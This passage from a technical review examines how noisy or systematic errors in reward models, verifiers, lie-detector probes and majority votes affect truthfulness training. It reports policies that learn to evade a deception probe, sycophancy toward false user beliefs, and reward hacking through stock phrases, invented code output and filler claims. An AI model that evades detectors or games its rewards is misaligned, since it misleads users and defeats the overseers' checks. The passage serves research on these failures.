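Half the sum gives w_T = 1.37, and half the difference gives w_B = 1.57.

| Response | Reward with random errors | Reward with systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Popular truth | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Unpopular truth | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Popular falsehood | 0 | 1.57 |
| Unpopular falsehood | 0 | 0 |

When label errors are systematic, the reward model ranks a popular falsehood above an unpopular truth. It also puts more weight on truth than before, so a developer who checked only whether the model responds to truth would miss this problem.

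### The condition for a wrong ranking

In this model, the learned reward ranks the popular falsehood above the truth exactly when the labels are right on fewer than half of the pairs where truth and common belief conflict. The number of such pairs makes no difference. If they were only 5% of the data, average label accuracy would be 92.5%, but the fitted weights would still be 1.37 and 1.57. Label accuracy can easily fall below half on some kinds of pairs. In the earlier example with shared errors, the labels were right on 43% of the pairs where only the retrieval check disagreed.

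Random label errors can't reverse the learned reward's ranking of responses as long as more than half of the labels are right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a correct ranking is enough when a developer uses the reward only to pick the best of several responses.

Real reward models use many features and cannot match every win rate exactly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra works for any feature that a response either has or lacks. For one prompt, let P be the chance that the labels prefer a particular response with the feature to a particular response without it. Then average the log-odds over all such comparisons:

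bias = E[ ln( P / (1 − P) ) ]

If the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the preferences exactly, responses with the feature get a higher average reward if and only if this bias is positive. If the fit is only approximate, a large enough positive bias still guarantees a higher average reward, and the required size grows with the average error of the fit.

The bias is an average of log-odds, so lopsided comparisons have a large effect on it. Suppose one true response competes with ten false ones. Nine of them beat it 60% of the time, and the tenth beats it 1% of the time. The false responses win 54% of all comparisons, but the bias is −0.09, so their average reward is lower than that of the true response. Nine of them still have higher rewards than the true response, and a policy trained hard to maximize reward will learn to produce those nine.

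Training also magnifies small gaps in reward. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β is the same constant as in DPO. If β is 0.1, the popular falsehood's reward lead of 0.20 multiplies its odds against the unpopular truth by 7.4. A model that started out giving the two answers equally often would then give the false one 88% of the time. With random errors, the truth leads by 0.85, which multiplies its odds by about 4,800. Labels that are 70% correct can therefore produce either an almost perfectly truthful policy or one that prefers popular misconceptions, depending on the pattern of errors.

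Shapira and colleagues looked for such biases in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, for instance a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had earned the higher average reward and less common on the rest.

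### Noisy verdicts in on-policy training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random errors affect on-policy training. Their theory covers GRPO with a verifier, a source whose accept-or-reject verdict is used directly as the reward.

Let f be the chance that the policy's response to a prompt is false. The argument has four steps.

1. A true response earns a reward of 1 at the verifier's true-positive rate, and a false response earns it at the false-positive rate. The difference in average reward is Youden's J.
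2. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation s. Subtraction affects true and false responses equally, so the difference becomes J/s.
3. Write f as σ(z). Reinforcing true responses lowers z and reinforcing false ones raises it. The average push on z is −f(1 − f) · J/s, which vanishes when all responses are true or all are false, because the group then offers no contrast.
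4. A small change in z changes f by f(1 − f) times as much.

With η as the learning rate, this gives

df/dt = −η · (J/s) · [f(1 − f)]²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether false responses become more or less common. If J is positive, they gradually disappear. If J is zero, their share has no tendency to change, and if J is negative, they come to dominate. As long as J stays positive, random errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

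Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit-test verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
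| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is clear, but training was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one. In theory, they are guaranteed to catch up only if training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The experiment had no such penalty. With one, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model, so in ordinary practice random errors lower final accuracy.

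False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The researchers link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts better results for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse. The standard deviation s explains the result better. When 87% of responses are wrong, a verifier that accepts few responses has a small s, and under the formula learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. The advantage reverses once more than half of the responses are right. Language models often get most of their facts right, so false positives may not do more harm than false negatives when the errors are random errors about facts.

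GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the relevant J is the one for that prompt. In the two-feature example, a verifier with the same accuracies would have a J of 0.9 on prompts where the truth is popular and −0.1 on prompts where it is unpopular. The average J is positive, at 0.4, but the policy would still get worse on the unpopular truths unless what it learned from the other prompts carried over.

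### Errors that the policy can reproduce

A policy can learn to write responses with a feature that the verifier wrongly accepts, although it cannot learn to trigger random errors. The false-positive rate then rises during training, and the J measured at the start is no longer accurate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into the verifier for an arithmetic task. Some versions wrongly rejected correct answers, such as those in a common format. These errors only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning for longer. One model switched to Chinese, and the other evaded the language detector.

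Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, and the models stopped improving. The researchers next had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward, but the outcome was worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model steadily in one direction.

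In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. With one keyword, the model still reasoned properly and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With another, it learned to write code and invent the output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the average true reward of responses containing a pattern with the average for all responses. Common patterns led to collapse if their responses were worse than average and to a plateau if they were better. Rare patterns with worse responses mostly faded away.

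Answers often agree with common belief, and those that do are usually true. If these results carry over, a policy trained on a source that rewards this agreement should improve until it reliably gives the popular answer, and then plateau.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in October 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. Policies often tolerate many random errors, but tolerance varies. In one study it cites, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was 0.4. In a different study, flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model.

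Errors that the policy can reproduce are much more dangerous. In one experiment, a language-model judge tended to accept a stock opening phrase with no answer after it, and eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of that phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. One policy ended up worse than it started when trained with judges that were at most 81% accurate, but improved with judges that were at least 92% accurate. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy means a J of about 0.6, so a positive J at the start is not enough to ensure that training improves the policy.

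Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment with errors that resemble a shared misconception, in which a model's own wrong answers served as the answer key for some of the questions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of these wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%. The loss was gradual, but a standard correction for label noise failed on these errors even with the true error rates.

### Error rates that change as the policy improves

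A better policy makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be harder to spot. One study in the review tested a verifier, without reference answers, on responses from increasingly strong models. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. If it had accepted 80% of correct responses throughout, its J would have fallen from 0.48 to −0.03. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest.

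That study involved no training. The clearest evidence from training comes from policies rewarded for matching their own majority answer, a form of consistency check. Such a policy can raise its agreement with itself by repeating one answer, whether or not it is true. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

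Similarly, when a weak judge scored medical answers against a checklist, the share of newly credited items for which the policy did not deserve credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. For verifiers that compare responses with a trusted answer key, Gupta and Joshi treat the shift in error rates as a hypothesis, because hardly anyone has measured it.

### Persistent errors that did little harm

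Not every systematic error spreads. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang reported an experiment with real errors instead of artificial ones. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, rewarding it either for passing these original tests or for passing about a hundred stricter ones. Zhang fixed the design in advance, including how large a gap would count as harmful.

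Reward was 8.4 percentage points higher under the original tests than under the stricter ones. A rule-based audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones found that 48% were actually wrong. Yet the model trained on the original tests solved only 0.2 percentage points fewer new exercises than the one trained on the stricter tests, and the data ruled out a gap much above 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and it did not grow in longer runs with two other small models.

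Zhang found that the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. In the exercise that produced the most of them, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. Each weak test accepted different mistakes, so the policy had no common trick to learn. But the models were small and trained for at most 800 steps, and a more capable policy might find one.

When a retrieval check relies on web pages with scattered errors, the resulting label errors may have little effect beyond the facts those pages get wrong. If one article gives a wrong date, the check rewards a wrong answer about that event, which teaches the policy little about other events. The policy may still learn the wrong date, and a test on new questions would not detect this.

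### DPO with unreliable comparisons

Offline training avoids the feedback between policy and verifier, but it can still fail if the comparisons are poor. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, January 2025) used small models to supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The larger model first trained on example answers written by the small model. A classifier built from the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's responses, and the larger model trained on those labels in several rounds of DPO.

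In all four settings, DPO improved little or not at all on the first stage, and sometimes lowered performance, largely because of errors in the comparisons. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with correct ones on school mathematics, DPO did improve the model, even though it had first been trained on faulty examples.

Unreliable comparisons are hard to use because both small and large values of the constant β cause problems. A small β worked best with correct labels because it let the policy move far from its starting point, but it made the policy worse when the labels were unreliable. In that case, only a narrow range of large values helped at all. This fits the exp(r/β) rule, under which a smaller β magnifies every gap in the reward, including the mistaken ones. But a large β also keeps the policy close to a model that has learned from bad examples.

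Ye and colleagues used the same kind of comparisons to edit the examples. They replaced an existing example when the classifier ranked a new response above it, changing up to 15% of the examples per round. They then retrained the original model from scratch. This method beat DPO in all four settings, and also when hurried human workers supplied the examples and comparisons.

Ordinary DPO can work with automatic labels. Tian and colleagues, for instance, used it with retrieval-based labels to make biographies much more accurate. Their labels were probably better than the small classifier's, and each was based on comparing the share of supported claims across whole biographies, which averages out some of the errors.

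### From mathematics and code to factual claims

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can check the outcome, and largely from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, although no gain is expected at J = 0. It gained 29.1 points from correct rewards. The model had probably seen many of the problems before, since it could complete more than half of them word for word from the first 60% of the text. Some of the tolerance for random errors on that benchmark may therefore come from memorization.

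Neither the two-feature derivation nor the role of J for a given prompt depends on the subject matter, but thresholds such as 40% flips or 81% accuracy probably won't transfer. Factual labels may also have a worse mix of errors than mathematical ones. A program that compares a final number with an answer key mostly errs by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. Probes, consistency checks and retrieval can all accept the same popular falsehood, for the reasons given earlier, and a policy can produce popular falsehoods without any special trick.

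The few direct tests on factual writing suggest that policies also exploit features other than popularity. In one of their GRPO runs, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave extra weight to the number of supported claims. The model wrote 88% more claims and its precision rose by 22 points, but a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 45.7% of the time. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported a rerun of several published training methods. About two fifths of the long answers contained filler, meaning claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the question. One method's reward rose with the amount of filler even though the reward included a relevance term, because the factuality term outweighed it.

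Filler is true, so a test that only counts false claims would miss this problem. A developer can check for it before training. For each feature that might mislead the sources, such as popularity, length or filler, they can sample pairs in which the less truthful response has more of that feature and check the labels. If fewer than half of those labels are right, the reward is likely to rank that feature above truth, regardless of the average accuracy.

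## Does training on these signals teach honesty or evasion?

The experiments with faulty verifiers showed that a policy can learn to write whatever a source wrongly accepts, so the source's accuracy measured before training may not hold afterwards.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are true. A source accepts all of these and a fifth of the false ones, so it catches 80% of falsehoods. Each accepted response gets a reward of 1, and each rejected one gets 0. The optimal policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), so with β at 0.1, an accepted response gains a factor of about 22,000 over a rejected one, and the rejected falsehoods almost disappear. True responses then make up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of the total, up from 50%. But the source accepts nearly all the remaining falsehoods, so the share it catches has fallen from 80% to almost zero.

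The outcome is much worse if accepted falsehoods receive slightly more reward than true responses, for instance because another part of the reward favours confident answers. An extra 0.5 of reward multiplies the odds of an accepted falsehood relative to a true response by exp(5), or about 148, and 97% of responses end up false.

How close training gets to this optimum depends partly on whether the source scores responses before or during training. With fixed labels, as in offline DPO, nothing the policy writes during training can affect the labels. With a live signal, as in GRPO, the source or a reward model that imitates it scores new responses, so the policy can learn by trial and error which falsehoods score well. Training also changes the source itself if the source is a probe that reads the policy's activations or a consistency check that samples from the policy.

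### Preference labels from a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a policy learns to be honest or to get past a probe. They had language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, and two possible answers. In one conversation, the assistant's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if the background information directly contradicts it, so the dataset tests whether a model reports what it has been told rather than whether its general knowledge is correct.

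The lie detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.99. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the true labels of 5% of the examples. They moved its threshold to vary its detection rate (the share of lies it caught) from about 35% to almost 100%. When it caught more than 99% of lies, it also flagged over 10% of truthful answers.

The labelling rule imitated raters who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie earned +2, a truthful answer +1, and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie is preferred to a truthful answer in 73% of pairs, and a detected lie is preferred in 12% (the paper gives 5% for detected lies, which doesn't match these rewards). Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the optimal policy is still to lie whenever the detector will miss it.

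Lying indiscriminately does not pay, however. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

−t + 2(1 − t) = 2 − 3t

which is less than the truth earns once t exceeds one third. At higher detection rates, a policy profits from lying only if it learns which lies pass.

The researchers used DPO to train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. For GRPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and used it to score the policy's fresh responses throughout training. Neither method used the detector again. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and in a check its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the policies, each tested on 100 prompts.

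| Training method | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across all the runs, GRPO produced mostly honest policies when the detection rate was high. Below a rate of about 70%, deception jumped to more than 85%, although the paper's estimates of the turning point range from 60% to 75%. The deceptive policies had learned to evade the detector. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie receives a reward of only 0.29, far less than the truth, but the detector missed nearly all of these policies' lies at the threshold used for labelling.

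With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. A DPO policy trains on only one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes the lies the detector misses. At a detection rate of 82%, about 23% of the labels favour the lie, so a policy could reach the observed 15% without learning anything about the detector. DPO also started from a fairly honest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave deceptive answers to 22% of the questions before any training, partly because some of the background information included instructions to lie.

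The penalty for moving away from the starting model strongly affected GRPO. At a detection rate of about 68%, policies with a weak penalty (β below 0.05) gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty mattered much less, probably because too few lies escaped detection for the reward model to learn to recognise them. Changing β made no clear difference to DPO. A strong penalty also preserves the starting model's misconceptions.

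When Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by training it on the exact rewards instead of noisy comparisons, GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce honest policies. This makes the effect of larger models hard to predict. Detectors work slightly better on larger models, but larger reward models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. Policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

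In the main experiment, a simulated expert reviewed every flagged answer, so truthful answers never lost reward by mistake. A variant closer to fully automatic labelling had no expert review, so flagged truthful answers also earned a reward of −1. GRPO policies were mostly honest at detection rates of 80% to 90%, but deception increased again above 90%, where the detector flagged many truthful answers too. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a developer cannot make a detector safe to train on just by lowering its threshold.

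Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, training on fixed responses, a strong penalty, and a separate detector not used for labelling. Their design is harsher than most factuality training because it rewards undetected falsehoods more than the truth. But developers often combine factuality with general preference labels, which can favour assertive answers, and this combination could recreate that bonus.

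### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a live signal and found no evidence of evasion. They trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims:

1. Gemma answered long factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims and checked each one with web search.
2. The researchers trained two probes to imitate Gemini. One located claims, and the other estimated the probability that a claim was false.
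3. When this probability was high, the policy opened a separate context and chose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. Another pair of probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by the original model's ratings of legibility and relevance.

The reward probes read the activations of the frozen starting model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations, only by changing what it wrote. Computing the rewards this way for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search.

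The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but most of that reduction came from corrections made while it was answering. Only about 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the policy was still writing an answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 attempts and used the reward probes to choose the best. The untrained Gemma made roughly 31% fewer false claims when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

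Even the 10 points are a side effect, because the probes rewarded only corrections and retractions. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if probes rewarded ordinary answers for appearing true.

The share of corrections that Gemini judged successful rose during training. If the policy had learned to fool the probes, their scores would have risen without this improvement. The policy also made about as many claims per answer as the original model (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so it did not become more accurate by making fewer claims. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so this test would not detect mistakes that they shared with Gemini. Prasad and colleagues also warn that training for longer than their 360 steps might lead to evasion.

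Prasad and colleagues' results likely differ from Cundy and Gleave's because Prasad and colleagues' reward contained no bonus for undetected falsehoods. Running the probes on a frozen model probably does not explain the difference, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and GRPO policies still evaded it through wording alone.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

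A policy that earns rewards for matching its own majority answer sets its own standard. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and p′ the same probability after one full round of training with the usual penalty. Then

p′ / (1 − p′) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

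If β is 1 and p starts at 40%, p rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Each update in real training moves p only part of the way, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, p approaches 100% whether that answer is right or wrong.

Taking more samples does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between chance errors from small samples and bias in the model's true majority. If a model gives a wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the right answer will sometimes win the vote in a small sample, but the wrong one will almost always win in a very large sample.

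Even so, accuracy often rises at first. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to each update combining many questions. A question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output, so the effects of wrong majority answers tend to cancel out unless they push the policy in a common direction. In five models, updates based on majority answers pointed on average in the same direction as updates based on correct answers.

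The direction also survived when Wilson and colleagues flipped 30% of the correct rewards at random, but not when they used response length to choose which rewards to flip. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity fell to 0.29 when they flipped 20% of the rewards by length and to −0.13 when they flipped 31%.

After a short training run on mathematics with majority rewards, the majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, although the policy had not trained on any of them. Training on correct answers worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on the full test set from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority rewards.

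Longer training runs often end badly. Three groups trained models on majority answers and used the correct answers only to measure progress: He and colleagues; Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*; and Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* In the table, DAPO is a collection of difficult contest problems.

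| Study | Model and training questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH problems | Matched training on correct answers, but collapsed after more than two passes through the data |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | Improved for 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO | Matched or beat training on correct answers at first, but collapsed by about step 1,000 even with the most stable settings |
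| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics and science | Improved |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, science | Improved briefly, then collapsed after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | No meaningful improvement |

The policy collapses because giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem.

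Accuracy seems to rise when the model's most common answers are already mostly right, and harder questions make the collapse happen sooner. Shafayat and colleagues delayed it by training only on the one-third of DAPO problems with the largest majorities, which they could select without knowing the correct answers. This helps with questions the model can already answer, but leaves out those where it has the most to learn.

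He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, while the model grew more confident in the other 22.

### Fixed and live majority labels

Shafayat and colleagues also generated the majority answers once, from the starting model, and kept them fixed throughout training. This prevented the collapse and gave accuracy similar to that from labels updated during training. With fixed labels, a policy that gives the same answer to every question gets little reward, because the labels don't change to match its answers.

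Rahman and colleagues found that policies can tolerate many label errors that stay fixed during training. They replaced the correct answers to some training questions with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, although Llama models did worse once half were wrong. The remaining labels were correct, unlike in an ordinary majority vote, so the comparison somewhat favours fixed labels.

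However, fixed labels can become outdated. Wilson and colleagues found that majority labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as live ones, but produced updates that captured far less of what correct answers would have taught. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shafayat and colleagues, who measured accuracy over a long run instead of the direction of individual updates. Fixed labels are safer over a long run, though live ones may teach more at first. A developer could combine the two by freezing the labels for a while, then generating new ones from a policy whose accuracy they have checked.

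Most of these results come from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one problem to the next. Factual errors may be more alike across questions, and Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worse where misconceptions are widespread. A policy can also learn a better way to calculate from other problems, but it usually can't work out an unfamiliar birth date from other questions.

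Altinisik and colleagues trained a model to answer a factual question, test the answer with a related question, and decline to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. Gemma-2-9B then answered 9.7% of trivia questions wrongly and 74.3% correctly, slightly better than when it declined whenever its sampled answers disagreed. But the researchers used reference answers to discard training examples in which a wrong answer had passed the consistency test. This removed the errors that a consistency reward would reinforce. They also excluded false statements from the text that the model learned to reproduce.

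### Are several sources harder to fool than one?

In the opening example, one source accepted a fifth of the false responses, and the optimal policy gave false responses 17% of the time. Suppose a developer uses three such sources and rewards only the responses that all three accept. If the sources err independently, 0.8% of the false responses pass, and by the same calculation less than 1% of the optimal policy's responses are false. A majority vote requires only two sources to accept a response, so 10.4% of the false responses pass and 9% of the policy's responses are false.

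A false response that passes is also less likely to turn up by chance when all three sources must accept it. If GRPO samples 16 responses per question from the starting policy, at least one false response passes a single source on 81% of questions, but at least one passes all three on only 6%. This slows evasion but does not rule it out, because training repeats the sampling many times.

Shared errors remove much of this benefit. If 10% of the original falsehoods match a misconception that all three sources rate as true, at least 9% of the optimal policy's responses will be false. Training then concentrates the policy's remaining errors where the panel is least reliable.

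Some experiments in mathematics support adding a different kind of check. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared answers across rephrased versions of a question, and the vote's accuracy stayed stable in three models where it fell sharply under ordinary majority rewards. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used external tools to reweight the vote, because wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority vote only selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof check determines whether it is rewarded. This avoided the collapse and performed about as well as training on correct answers.

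These methods probably help less with facts. A model that wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia will usually give the same answer however the question is phrased, and a retrieval check is much less reliable than a proof checker. None of these experiments trained a policy against a panel of truthfulness sources and then measured evasion, and the question appears to be open. A developer who tries this should regularly check a sample of the responses that every source accepts. If the share of false ones rises during training, the policy is learning to pass the panel's checks with false responses.

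## Do combined signals train more truthful models than single ones?

The closest direct test is a November 2025 summarisation study by Ye and colleagues. They trained the same models on preference labels from one metric and from two, so the results show the effect of adding a second signal. "Truthful" here means only that a summary agrees with its source document. Both metrics therefore resemble retrieval checks that already have the right document.

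### Two metrics voting on nearly identical summaries

The study used four models to generate one-sentence summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The models were BART (an older summariser with 406 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA 3.2 (3 billion) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion).

Each preference pair contained two summaries that differed by only a few words. One was the top output of beam search, which tracks several of the most probable partial texts at once. The other was either the runner-up from the same search or the output of greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Because the summaries are so similar, errors that depend on length or style largely cancel.

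Two metrics then labelled each pair. SBERTScore matches each summary sentence to the document sentence closest in meaning. SummaC uses a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Ye and colleagues dropped those pairs and trained on the rest with DPO. If the two metrics were equally accurate and erred independently, these disagreement rates would put each one's accuracy at 75–84%, and the filter would raise the accuracy of the labels to 90–96%. Labels from only two metrics are not enough to test either assumption.

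The table gives the results on AlignScore, a third metric of how well the document supports the summary.

| Dataset and model | Second summary | Before training | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both | Both, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | Runner-up | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| XSum, BART | Greedy | 61.9 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| XSum, GPT-J | Runner-up | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
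| XSum, GPT-J | Greedy | 59.7 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| XSum, LLaMA | Runner-up | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| XSum, LLaMA | Greedy | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| XSum, DeepSeek | Runner-up | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| XSum, DeepSeek | Greedy | 82.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| TL;DR, BART | Runner-up | 84.9 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| TL;DR, BART | Greedy | 84.9 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
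| TL;DR, GPT-J | Runner-up | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | Greedy | 89.6 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | Runner-up | 91.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | Greedy | 91.4 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek | Runner-up | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| TL;DR, DeepSeek | Greedy | 89.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

Combining both metrics with the filter beat the better single metric in 15 of the 16 settings, by 2.3 points on average. In practice the advantage is larger, because a developer would not know in advance which metric would do better. SummaC was better in six of the eight XSum settings, and SBERTScore in six of the eight TL;DR settings. On average, the filtered combination beat SBERTScore by 4.1 points and SummaC by 3.4.

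Training on a single metric left the model scoring lower than before training in 13 of 32 cases, while training on both metrics never did, with or without the filter.

Most of the average gain came from the filter. Without it, combining two metrics beat the better single metric by only 0.8 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from one GPT-J setting, and BART on XSum did slightly worse. The unfiltered data apparently contained pairs that the metrics disagreed on, labelled both ways. Opposite labels on the same pair pull the reward gap towards zero, much as a soft label of 50% would. But on TL;DR, the filter lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J by 0.2 to 1.9 points. Their unfiltered scores were already between 94 and 96, so cleaner labels may have helped them less than the smaller training set hurt.

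It is unclear how much of the filter's benefit depends on a second metric. A metric is most likely to be wrong when it gives the two summaries similar scores, and a developer could drop those pairs using that metric alone. Ye and colleagues did not test this single-metric filter. In Afzali and colleagues' experiments with a single small annotator, keeping only its most confident labels worked better than keeping them all.

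The evaluation also has weaknesses. AlignScore and SummaC both judge whether one text follows from another, so a model that learned to exploit SummaC's errors might also score well on AlignScore. FactCC scores improved for all four models on both datasets (BART's rose from 65.7 to 83.3 on XSum), but FactCC is another automatic metric that works in a similar way. The study reports no human ratings of the trained models' summaries.

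GPT-4o-mini preferred the overall quality of the summaries from before training in seven of eight cases, with the trained models winning between 39.0% and 51.4% of comparisons. According to its explanations, the earlier summaries contained more detail. Part of the improvement in factual consistency therefore probably came from saying less. Retrieval checks are similarly biased towards short, safe responses.

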